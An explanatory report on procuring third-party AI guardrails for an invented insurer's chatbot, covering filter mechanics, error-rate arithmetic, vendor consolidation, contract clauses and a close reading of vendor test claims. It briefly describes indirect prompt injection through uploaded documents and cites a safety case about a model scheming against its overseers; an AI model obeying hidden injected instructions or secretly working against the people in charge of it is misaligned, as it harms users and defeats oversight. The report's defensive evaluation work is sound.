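# Third-party AI safety components: procurement, performance claims and liability

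## What a bought safety component does and who depends on it

A guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, changes or flags some of them. A company that offers customers a chatbot can rely on the developer's safety training of the model and add a guardrail as a further layer. Many companies buy their guardrails. The company that sells or licenses a guardrail (the vendor) makes claims about how well it works, and the organisation that installs it in its own product (the buyer) relies on those claims. The product's users rely on them too, usually without knowing that the guardrail exists.

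Because a guardrail sits outside the model, one company can sell it for use with another company's model. NSS Labs, which tests security products, defines "AI Protection Systems" as those that operate outside the model, application or agent. An agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for instance by changing a customer's record, rather than only writing text. *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), from the test laboratory SecureIQLab, gives a definition that also covers the documents a system fetches while preparing an answer.

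This report uses one invented example throughout. A health insurer runs a support chatbot on one company's language model and has bought a filter from another company. The filter's vendor advertises that it catches 99% of harmful replies. The chatbot produces a million replies a month. Most are about claim forms and coverage, but some are about medicines and symptoms, and a member who stops taking a prescribed drug on the chatbot's advice could end up in hospital.

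### One request from question to answer

A member asks her insurer's AI application whether she can skip her blood-pressure tablets while her claim is pending. The application first sends her message to an input check, which looks for forbidden subjects, personal data and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a check that compares a message with all the customer's guardrail policies in parallel. If the member's message breaches one, she gets a refusal that the insurer wrote in advance.

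Her question is legitimate, so it goes on to the model, which writes a reply. An output check examines the reply before she sees it. The 99% claim is about this check. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three possible actions: block the reply, mask sensitive details such as names, or only record the detection. If the guardrail blocks the reply, the insurer still pays for both checks and for the text the model wrote.

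Detecting a bad reply and stopping it can be separate jobs. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends that customers start in a mode that only logs violations, so that they learn how often the filter would block. Even in blocking mode, Google's service returns a verdict, and the application that called it must block the reply. One Amazon interface, described in AWS's *Concepts*, returns only scores and leaves every decision to the customer. So the filter could correctly flag a dangerous answer about the tablets, and the member could still receive it because someone at the insurer left the system in logging mode. Anyone assigning blame for an injury will need to know which company was responsible for stopping the reply.

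Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it. Redpanda's software, which can sit between an application and its model, holds this text in batches and releases each batch once the guardrail allows it. If a later batch fails, the member sees the refusal message in its place, but she has already read the earlier batches.

The guardrail may also lack the context needed to recognize a dangerous reply. Google's service inspects each prompt and response separately, with no record of the conversation. If the member named her drug three messages ago and now asks only whether she can skip it for a while, the answer "yes, a week or two is fine" would look harmless on its own. Amazon's score-only interface accepts a sequence of messages, so products differ on this point and a buyer can ask about it.

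Agents need checks on more than the model's inputs and outputs. *Towards AI-Safety-by-Design* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 papers and found that existing guardrails mainly covered those two points, although real systems also contain search components and outside tools. The large platforms have since begun to fill that gap. Microsoft offers four checkpoints in Foundry, its service for building AI applications: the user's message, the agent's proposed call to a tool, whatever the tool returns, and the final answer. Checking what the tool returns matters because a letter that a member uploads can contain hidden instructions to the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In June 2026 Microsoft still labelled its agent guardrails a preview, and they cover only agents built in its own agent service.

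In Foundry, a guardrail on an agent completely overrides the one on the underlying model, which a buyer may not expect. If the insurer set strict controls on the model and later gave the agent a looser guardrail, the looser one would apply, and tool calls would go unscanned unless someone had turned on that check.

### Rules, classifiers and judges

The simplest guardrails are rules, such as a list of banned words, a pattern that matches card numbers, or a ban on a particular tool. A rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see why. But it covers only the cases its author anticipated. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on intercepting agents' tool calls, notes that the coverage and precision of the pattern-matching rules published by the company Invariant Labs depend on the policy the user supplies. Rules also handle meaning poorly. For example, the words "stop taking the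 tablets" can appear both in a dangerous reply and in a warning never to stop taking the tablets without asking a doctor.

Trained classifiers deal with meaning by learning from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. It has to infer the boundary from these examples because it never receives the written policy behind the labels. Such classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but a change of policy means training them again. A second 2026 paper with the main title *AgentTrust*, which proposes a self-improving layer for checking agents' actions, notes that trained classifiers also tend to lose accuracy on material unlike their training data and under simple evasions. This should worry the insurer, because a classifier trained on hate speech and weapons questions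 may have had few examples of conversations about dosage.

The third method uses a language model as a judge. The model receives a written policy and the text to check, and returns a verdict, often with its reasoning. The insurer could write "no reply may advise a change of medication" and revise it the same day without retraining the model, but each check would take more time and computing power. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading model. Internally, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as self-harm, which a reasoning model then reviews. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the computing power used.

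Commercial products often combine these methods, so the labels overlap. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a small language model that Meta trained further to act as a classifier. A buyer mainly needs to know which method handles the harm it cares about most.

No guardrail can enforce every policy perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for models that can produce any finite text. A guardrail for such a model can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Such an algorithm is easy to write for a policy like "no sixteen-digit numbers", but nobody has one for "no medically dangerous advice". Where none exists, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof rules out a general promise of perfection, but it doesn't establish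 how often a particular product errs, which has to be measured.

### Four ways to count errors

Suppose the insurer's staff read 10,000 of the chatbot's draft replies, judge 100 of them harmful, and compare their judgments with the filter's. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Filter flags the reply | Filter passes the reply | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful replies | 99 | 1 | 100 |
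| Harmless replies | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 297 | 9,703 | 10,000 |

- **Detection rate** (also called recall) is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches: 99 of 100, or 99%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- **Base rate** is the share of all traffic that is in fact harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 99 of 297, or about 33%.

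The advertised detection rate is correct for this table, but two out of every three replies that the filter stops are harmless. Each time, a member who asked a fair question got a refusal. A buyer could not have learned this from the detection rate, since a filter that blocked every reply would have a detection rate of 100%. Precision also depends on the base rate. If fewer than one in a hundred replies were harmful, as may well be true for an insurer, the same filter would have lower precision. This is one reason to test on the buyer's own traffic.

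A product's detection rate also varies with its settings. Google Cloud lets customers choose whether to flag only content that very probably breaks a policy or anything with even a slight sign of a violation. The second setting catches more but produces more false alarms, and Google advises against it for general categories such as hate speech. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without the setting used to measure it. It also needs a date, because the underlying models can change. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and tells customers to keep testing.

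Detection rate, false positive rate and precision describe how the filter performs, but the insurer cares about the whole chatbot. A model with good safety training may refuse many bad requests on its own, so a filter that catches the same requests would add little. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) therefore compares complete systems: a model with no filter, the same model with the guardrail Jev checking prompts, and a tiered version. The tiered version blocks prompts with high risk scores, admits those with low scores, and has Jev check the model's answers to the rest. The comparison covers the harmful prompts each system answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

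### Who sells guardrails

The insurer could get a guardrail from its cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell guardrails alongside their AI services, and Google also offers its version to customers of other clouds.

The insurer could also download a safety classifier for free. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on attacking and defending language models, uses six open-weight classifiers for comparison, which anyone can download and run: ShieldGemma, Nemotron Safety Guard, Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is also free. But the insurer would have to run the model itself and would normally have no vendor to call when it fails.

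Security companies entered the market mostly by buying start-ups. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight such deals in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total, and attributed them partly to a race for talent and partly to fear of being the only large security company without an AI product. The buying continued in 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Fortinet expands AI security portfolio with Virtue AI acquisition* cover two deals from August. In November, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reported two more. Some of these start-ups mainly test AI systems or track their use, so the table covers more than guardrails.

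| Start-up | Acquirer | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | by autumn 2025 | $650 million |
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | by autumn 2025 | about $500 million |
| Aim Security | Cato Networks | by autumn 2025 | $300–350 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | by autumn 2025 | about $300 million |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | by autumn 2025 | $260 million |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | by autumn 2025 | about $250 million |
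| CalypsoAI | F5 | by autumn 2025 | $180 million |
| Apex Security | Tenable | by autumn 2025 | about $105 million |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | – |
| Virtue AI | Fortinet | August 2026 | – |
| Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | announced November 2026 | $495 million together |

A product can change after its vendor is sold. A filter that the insurer chose as a separate tool may become one feature of a larger security package, and Forrester advises customers to ask which functions work now, which will come later, and whether the vendor will sell them separately. The people who work on the product may also leave. The law firm Cooley (2026) advised Virtue AI on an "acqui-hire" by Meta, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, and later on its sale to Fortinet, so a buyer of Virtue AI's software would want to know who maintains it today.

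Some specialists, including HiddenLayer and Alice, remain separate companies. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Alice, formerly ActiveFence, spent years in content moderation, helping online platforms find extremist material, fraud and abuse. *Why We Became Alice* (Bar, 2026) is the company's own account of its name change in January 2026 and its current products, which include the guardrail WonderFence. In August it raised $140 million in a round led by Apax Digital, and press reports also named SentinelOne as an investor (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*). SentinelOne already owns Prompt Security, so it could have a stake in two rival bidders on the insurer's shortlist.

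Testing companies are also being acquired. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests AI agents for security flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). A buyer that wants an outside opinion on a guardrail or a model therefore has to check who owns the tester.

### The people along the chain

The vendor sells to the insurer under a contract. The member has a contract with the insurer but none with the vendor, whose name she has probably never heard. Someone who has no contract with either company can also be harmed. Suppose the member asks the chatbot about her father's heart medicine, halves his dose on its advice, and he falls ill, though he has never used the chatbot himself.

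Parties further along the same path know less about the filter. The vendor knows how it tested the filter. The insurer knows what its members ask and which settings it chose, but it may have seen only the percentage the vendor advertised. The member and her father know none of this and cannot protect themselves against a weak filter.

Four legal and institutional tools apply to different parts of the chain. Contract law holds the vendor and the insurer to their promises to each other, subject to any agreed limit on damages. Deception law lets regulators, and in some places customers or competitors, act against vendors for misleading advertising. Product liability lets an injured person such as the father seek compensation from the maker of a defective product without a contract between them, if the law treats the software as a product and covers his kind of loss. Certification gives buyers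 a statement from an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard.

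## Setting requirements and drawing up a shortlist

The insurer can reject an unsuitable filter until it signs a contract. To judge whether a filter is suitable, it needs a written requirement that states which replies the filter must stop and how many mistakes the insurer will accept. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many companies instead start with the products they already own.

### How companies choose today

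In December 2025 a research firm surveyed security executives at 300 large American companies for Pentera, which sells security testing. According to Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), 75% protected their AI systems with existing tools not specific to AI, such as cloud security software. Only 11% had tools designed for AI, though 64% were evaluating some. Half named a lack of expertise as one of their two biggest barriers, while only 17% named budget. The figures are rough, because a third of respondents also said they had no technical controls for AI, so at least 8% must have given both that answer and the one about existing tools.

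Vendors that sell guardrails separately also face customers who want fewer suppliers. ETR (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that 35% expected to add vendors, down from 51% in 2024. The consultancy BCG reports that cloud providers and start-ups often win contracts because their products are easy to integrate or serve a niche. An insurer that already runs its chatbot on a large cloud would therefore be tempted to switch on the cloud provider's own guardrail. This avoids a separate contract and some engineering work, but being easy to install doesn't show that the filter catches bad advice about dosage.

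Buyers who look to analysts for guidance should check who paid for it. TAG's *Enterprise AI Security Handbook 2026* (2026) argues that vendors, investors and analysts all have inherent biases. TAG is itself an analyst firm, and the security vendor Orca hosts the handbook on its website. KuppingerCole's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) offers a framework for evaluating any vendor's guardrail and uses F5's product as its worked example. Palo Alto Networks' *Winning the AI Race Starts with the Right Security Platform* (2025) cites two reports by the analyst firm Gartner in support of buying one platform, which Palo Alto Networks sells, rather than separate products.

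Many buyers also send vendors a security questionnaire or run a short trial. A typical questionnaire covers the vendor's own security, such as encryption and staff access, so a vendor with a poor filter could still answer it perfectly. A trial is more useful if the buyer chooses the test material. There are no good figures on how many buyers do either before signing a guardrail contract.

There is little evidence on how companies buy these components. Most surveys ask about AI security as a whole, and their answers can differ widely. Pentera found that 1% of companies had a dedicated budget for AI security. A few months later, Storm, Bartus and Wang put the figure at 78% in *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security*. They work for Felicis, which invests in the field, and polled 45 people. Stated plans are also a poor guide to practice. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) studied security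 staff who use language models. Nearly all participants recommended having the model consult retrieved documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing so.

Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that engineers under time pressure often make a filter the main protection, when it should be the backup, because it doesn't require retraining the model. They work for a company that sells AI governance software and offer no data, but their account is plausible. It fits the surveys and would explain why a company can buy a filter before anyone has written down what it is for.

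### Writing the requirement

NSS Labs' *Evaluating enterprise AI security* is the fullest public list of questions for guardrail buyers. It covers seven areas: hostile inputs, leaks in outputs, behaviour under strain, management of policies, agents, logs, and connections to other software. NSS Labs sells testing, and it wrote the paper with staff from F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails. F5's copy carries advertisements for F5's own test results between the sections. The questions are still good, but their breadth favours large products. A small classifier that only catches dangerous medical advice would fail most of the list, even though it might be exactly what the insurer needs.

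So the insurer should begin with the harms its own chatbot could cause and take questions from the list as they become relevant. The chatbot could give dangerous medical advice, reveal one member's data to another, or obey instructions hidden in an uploaded letter. Each harm needs its own requirement, because a filter may handle one well and another badly. Some harms may need a different control. Burt and colleagues point out, for example, that a system can discriminate without triggering any filter.

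The description of a harm has to be precise enough for two staff members to sort the same replies the same way. "Unsafe medical content" is too vague. "Advises a member to stop, skip or change the dose of a prescribed medicine without first asking a doctor or pharmacist" is much better, especially with examples of replies that the filter must let through, such as a warning against stopping a medicine or an answer about whether the plan covers it.

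Next come the error rates. It is easier to decide how many mistakes are tolerable than to pick a percentage, so the insurer can start from monthly counts and work backwards. Let *N* be the number of replies a month, *b* the base rate of this particular harm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

- dangerous replies missed = *N* × *b* × (1 − *d*)
- harmless replies blocked = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*

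Suppose staff read a sample of the chatbot's million monthly replies and estimate that one in 1,000 contains dangerous medication advice, which makes 1,000 a month. If the insurer will accept at most 20 misses a month, the filter must catch 980 of the 1,000, a detection rate of 98%. If the insurer will accept 2,000 wrongly blocked replies out of the 999,000 harmless ones, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.2%.

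The filter from the earlier example, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2%, would meet the first limit but exceed the second tenfold, refusing almost 20,000 fair questions a month. It would still have met the requirements of an insurer that asked only for "at least 98% detection".

Someone senior should sign off on the figure of 20, since it means accepting that 20 members a month may read dangerous advice. The figure also depends on the estimated base rate. If three replies in 1,000 were dangerous, the same 98% filter would miss 60 a month. The insurer should therefore record the estimate beside the limit and revisit both once it can measure the rate in real traffic.

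Delay and cost need limits too. NSS Labs advises buyers to ask for delay figures under production load, because a filter that is quick in a demonstration may slow down at the busiest hour. The cost includes staff time to review flagged replies as well as the price per check. At the limits above, the filter would flag about 2,980 replies a month, which would take nurses roughly 100 hours to review at two minutes each.

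The insurer must also decide what happens when the filter crashes or takes too long. The system can either "fail open", sending replies unchecked, or "fail closed", sending none. One day of failing open would release about 33,000 unchecked replies, of which about 33 would be dangerous, more than the allowance for the whole month. Failing closed would shut down a chatbot that mostly answers questions about claim forms. NSS Labs recommends neither blocking everything nor silently letting everything through. While the filter is down, the insurer could use a simple word rule that replaces any reply mentioning a medicine, dose or symptom with a referral to the nurse line and lets the rest through. The rule would be crude, but the insurer would need it for only a few hours.

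Logs matter most when a member's lawyer or a regulator asks, months later, what happened. NSS Labs wants them to contain enough detail to reconstruct a request from start to finish, including the original prompt, any documents the system fetched, the version of each policy it applied, the model's answer and the answer the user saw. The insurer should add the filter's version and sensitivity setting. Because these logs will contain health information, the requirement also has to limit who can read them and how long the insurer keeps them.

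Here is the finished requirement for one harm, with invented figures.

| Item | Requirement for the output filter |
|---|---|
| Harm to stop | A reply that advises a member to stop, skip or change the dose of a prescribed medicine without first asking a doctor or pharmacist |
| Replies that must pass | Warnings against stopping a medicine; answers about coverage and refills |
| Missed replies | At most 20 a month; detection rate of at least 98% if one reply in 1,000 is dangerous |
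| Wrongly blocked replies | At most 2,000 a month; false positive rate of at most 0.2% |
| Context | The filter receives the whole conversation as well as the latest reply |
| Delay | At most 0.3 seconds for 99% of replies at the busiest hour; the member sees no text before the check ends |
| Cost | At most $2,000 a month for a million checks, plus 100 hours of nurse time |
| Failure | After one second without a verdict, the reserve word rule applies and the system alerts the duty engineer |
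| Logs | Conversation, fetched documents, model's reply, verdict, final reply, and versions of policy and filter; access for named staff only |
| Changes | The vendor gives notice before changing the filter, and the insurer repeats its test |

### Conditions attached to a vendor's claim

A filter can meet every requirement in this table in the vendor's tests and still fail at the insurer, because the vendor tested it under different conditions. Engineers who build cars and industrial machinery have dealt with this problem for decades. They call the stated conditions under which a component's safety claim holds its *assumptions of use*.

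A chip maker may design a controller for electric brakes without knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip maker makes assumptions about what the car will require of the part and what will surround it, for example that a separate circuit will cut the power within a certain time. It designs and tests the part to fit these assumptions and gives the car maker the list. The car maker checks each one against the real car. If an assumption is false, the car maker must change the car, have the part changed, or show through new analysis that the difference is harmless. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has a similar document called a safety manual, which sets out how a component can fail and the limits on its use.

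A guardrail vendor could also put its assumptions in writing. Its 99% claim might assume English text, a particular sensitivity setting, and access to the full conversation. If the insurer's software sends only the latest reply, the claim doesn't apply to the insurer's chatbot, even though nobody has lied. An engineer could find this mismatch in an afternoon if the assumptions were written down. Otherwise, the insurer may discover it only after someone is injured.

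In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers of advanced AI models supply such documents. Over 12 weeks, a small team played the staff of an invented robot maker that wanted a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. They tried to reuse Google DeepMind's published *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it.

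The reuse failed for reasons relevant to guardrail buyers. The safety case covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The team took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while the robot maker wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. The argument also had known but unanswered objections. In the end the team redrew the system with its own extra controls and downgraded the decision from deploying the agent to investing in further controls and evidence.

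Barrett and colleagues want suppliers to provide the conditions of use, an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, and test results for an identified configuration. The trial used an invented company and a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show how well the idea would work for a commercial filter. A filter should be an easier case, since it has one narrow job and the buyer can count its errors. The analogy with brakes is weaker for attacks, because engineers can measure in advance how a brake controller wears out, whereas people trying to get past a filter look for whatever its maker did not test. A vendor's stated assumptions should therefore include which kinds of attack it tested and when.

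### What public buyers must ask for

Government agencies have rules on what to request, and private companies can borrow from them. The main American text on which documents to request is memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), published as Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It took effect in December 2025 and will lapse after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. It supplements OMB's more general *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, from April 2025. A Department of Energy policy letter (2026) added M-26-04 to the department's purchasing rules in May.

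The memo is meant to keep ideological bias out of the language models that agencies buy, and safety filters are a minor part of it. Agencies must request a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask which outputs the safety filters restrict, and which classifiers or filters a reseller has added to someone else's model. An agency could therefore follow the memo fully and never learn a filter's detection rate. Hickok (2026) also criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

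A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, is closer to what a guardrail buyer needs. It took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's usual rules that stands until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens safety guardrails. The government may also run its own automated tests, including safety tests, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

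The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's standard agreement. It applies when the government buys a product that has a language model as a material feature and government data passes through that model. Contractors must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that help to develop, deploy or monitor the model. A guardrail vendor whose service reads an agency's prompts would probably count as such a subcontractor, even if it never dealt with the agency directly.

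Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that private buyers copy the structure of the clause: notice of a change, access to the new version, and the right to test it. The insurer has less bargaining power than the federal government and may not get all three. Access and testing are the most important to secure, because with notice alone the insurer would know that the filter had changed but not whether it still met the 98%.

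The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are voluntary. A community of public buyers backed by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, using one version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for other systems. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, are advisory and encourage departments to describe the problem they want solved before they choose a product.

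### Building, downloading or buying

Once the insurer has set its requirement, it can ask whether it needs to buy anything. No published study seems to compare the cost and accuracy of the three routes on the same task. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) offers governments a framework, but for whole language models rather than filters. Its point that a system is worth little if people stop using it also applies to filters, because members who keep getting refusals will phone the call centre instead.

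Building a trained classifier takes more data than the insurer is likely to have. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, staff would have to read about a million replies to find 1,000 real examples, and OpenAI's comparison of methods refers to tens of thousands of examples. Invented examples could fill part of the gap. Writing a rule or setting up a language model as a judge is far quicker, and a small team could try both in a week. The insurer would then have to maintain the result for as long as the chatbot runs.

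An insurer can use a free classifier without training data of its own. It can keep conversations on its own machines and decide when to change versions, but it has to watch for new kinds of attack itself. The online handbook Agentic Software Engineering describes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a free software package that can combine such classifiers with a company's own rules. American agencies are exempt from M-26-04's requirements when they take a model under a free, open-source licence, but they are still expected to examine it before use.

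Buying makes most sense when the vendor has something the insurer cannot easily produce, such as a large collection of recent attacks or engineers on call at night. It also lets the insurer hold the vendor to any promises in the contract. The insurer can combine bought and in-house components, for instance by buying a filter for attacks and hidden instructions and building its own judge for medication advice.

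The shortlist should therefore include at least one free classifier, set up by the insurer's own engineers, as a baseline. If a paid product doesn't beat it on the insurer's requirement, the insurer needs another reason to pay for that product. The shortlist should also include one or two products from specialist vendors and the cloud provider's guardrail, which is probably the easiest to install.

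Each vendor gets the same requirement, answers it line by line and attaches its assumptions of use. A laboratory rating or a certificate can help narrow a long list, but neither replaces an answer about the harm in question. NSS Labs gives some useful warning signs: the vendor cannot explain why its product blocked a particular reply, has no error figures from real use, or cannot describe what happens when a component fails. The insurer should also ask every vendor for a trial on the insurer's own replies, and drop any vendor that refuses.

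## Reading a performance claim and the test behind it

The vendors on the insurer's shortlist will answer its requirement with figures, often from their own marketing. According to KuppingerCole, vendors rarely back claims about guardrails with tests that others could repeat. The insurer can still work out what most figures measure, and it can find out what a vendor omitted by asking a few direct questions.

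### Five kinds of claim

F5, which sells software that protects web applications, got its guardrail by acquiring CalypsoAI and now calls it F5 AI Guardrails. On March 23, 2026, F5 (2026) announced two results for it from the test laboratory SecureIQLab. Most examples in the table come from F5's pages about these tests. The ranking comes from Palo Alto Networks' *SecureIQLab Report*, which advertises a cloud firewall.

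| Kind of claim | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall score | F5: "a total security score of 97.09%" | Which parts make up the score, and how much does each count? What did the worst part score? |
| Block rate | F5: 19,356 of 19,679 attacks blocked | Who chose the attacks? Which settings did the tester use? How many harmless items did the product block? |
| Rank against rivals | Palo Alto Networks: "one of only eight vendors" to pass a test | How many took part? Who chose each rival's settings? How many items separate the top products? |
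| Compliance promise | F5: "protecting against GDPR violations" | Which legal duty does the product help with? What must the buyer still do? |
| Absolute promise | F5: the customer's limits hold "regardless of how sophisticated the attack" | Under what conditions? Which attacks have got through? |

For every claim, the insurer should also ask who paid for the test, when it took place, and which version of the product the tester used.

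An overall score such as F5's 97.09% can hide large differences between its parts. It covers automated bots, attempts to overload a server, and attacks on both websites and AI, and it measures the guardrail working together with F5's web firewall. F5's page about the test lists perfect scores in six of ten categories of website attack and an average of 92.1% across all ten. If that is a simple average, the four unlisted categories averaged only about 80%. A buyer can do the same calculation whenever a vendor publishes an average alongside its best results.

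A single accuracy figure can mislead even more. Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a filter handles correctly. If one in 1,000 of the chatbot's replies is dangerous, a filter that never blocks anything is 99.9% accurate.

About two-thirds of the 12 cloud firewalls that SecureIQLab (2026) compared in that test passed, so Palo Alto Networks' ranking is less exclusive than it sounds. A buyer would learn more from the products' scores for stopping attacks, which ranged from 36.3% to 98.5%, and from the group's average against advanced methods of evading a firewall, which was less than 50%.

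The compliance promise refers to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. F5 argues that its guardrail stops people from tricking a model into revealing confidential information, which would help prevent one kind of leak. But the GDPR also requires the insurer to limit the purposes for which it uses personal data and how long it keeps the data, and to let people see their own records, none of which an output filter can do.

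*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt, so no vendor can truthfully promise that a fixed product stops all attacks. As NIST explained in June 2026, the proof extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, which showed that a mathematical system built on a finite number of rules cannot settle every question. A vendor can add a rule for each new attack it discovers, but some other prompt will always get past the longer list. Neither this proof nor the one in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives an error rate for any product, but F5's own figures show that about one attack in 150 got through in the category it advertises with the words "regardless of how sophisticated the attack".

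### F5's 98.36%

SecureIQLab sent F5 AI Guardrails 19,679 attacks in ten categories. The product blocked 19,356, or 98.36%, and let 323 through. F5's arithmetic is correct, but its download page rounds the number of attacks up to "20K+".

All 19,679 items were attacks, so 98.36% is a detection rate. F5's announcement and download page give no false positive rate for this test. F5 almost certainly knows that buyers want this figure, because its staff helped to write NSS Labs' guide for buyers. The guide advises buyers to expect vendors to disclose their test method, the limits of its coverage and the trade-off with false positives. F5 does publish a score of 93.4% for "false positive avoidance" from the other SecureIQLab test, but that score is for its web firewall.

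F5 has published results for six of the ten categories, but a buyer has to read two of its web pages to find all six.

| Category | Attacks blocked | In the announcement | On the download page |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Toxic output | 99.72% | yes | no |
| Harmful content and bias | 99.67% | yes | yes |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% | yes | yes |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 99.01% | yes | yes |
| Excessive agency (an agent acting beyond its permissions) | 98.68% | yes | yes |
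| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% | no | yes |
| Four other categories | – | no | no |

All five results in the announcement are above the total of 98.36%. The other five categories, taken together, must therefore be below it.

The missing category matters to the insurer, which wants a filter for replies. The insurer estimated that the chatbot writes 1,000 dangerous replies a month. A filter that caught 98.36% of them would miss about 16, within the insurer's limit of 20, while one that caught 95.7% would miss 43. Neither figure predicts how the product would handle medication advice, because F5's pages don't indicate that the test included any. But a buyer who saw only the announcement would have no reason to ask about unsafe outputs.

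F5's pages also leave out the product's version and settings, but are clearer about who arranged the test. According to the F5 download page, "F5 engaged SecureIQLab", so the test was commissioned, meaning that the vendor asked or paid for it. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. That is a safeguard, since a vendor that picks the attacks can pick ones its product already stops, but it doesn't prevent a vendor from choosing when to be tested or which results to advertise. The laboratory also has an incentive to keep F5 as a customer, since F5's *Third-party testing* lists three SecureIQLab reports, including one on data storage speed. This doesn't show that the laboratory favoured F5, but the insurer should ask whether F5 commissioned any tests that it did not publish.

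In the other, smaller test in F5's announcement, the guardrail and the web firewall together blocked 95% of prompt injection attacks. The guardrail alone blocked 99.33% in the larger test, so the share that got through was more than seven times as high in the smaller one.

The two tests differed in several ways. The one with the lower score used about 40 test cases and roughly 2,000 items, some of them harmless, and ran ordinary business traffic in the background. Most of its categories concerned websites, bots and overloading, and only two concerned AI. It may therefore have included few prompt injections, and if so, a handful of misses could move the percentage by several points. Harder attacks or different settings could also explain the lower score. The extra firewall is unlikely to explain it, because a second layer should stop more attacks.

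F5 supplies both full reports to anyone who fills in a form. The insurer should get them and compare the prompts, the settings and the number of injections before deciding which figure to believe. Until then, 95% is the safer figure for planning.

F5 also advertises that adding its guardrail raised protection against attacks on language models from 19% to 97%. The 19% is the score of the web firewall alone, which F5 built for other kinds of attack. The free classifier on the insurer's shortlist would be a more useful baseline.

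### When a vendor tests its rivals

Some vendors run their own comparisons. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested four products and ranked DKnownAI Guard first. The team works for Beijing Caizhi Tech, the vendor of DKnownAI Guard.

The team drew 1,018 items at random from eight public collections of attacks and harmful requests. The collections labelled every item as harmful. The company's reviewers relabelled each one by hand and decided that 852 should be blocked and 166 posed no real threat. The team then sent all 1,018 items to each product.

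| Product | Harmful items caught (of 852) | Harmless items blocked (of 166) |
|---|---:|---:|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 (96.5%) | 16 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 (95.3%) | 21 (12.7%) |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 (87.2%) | 17 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 (83.9%) | 24 (14.5%) |

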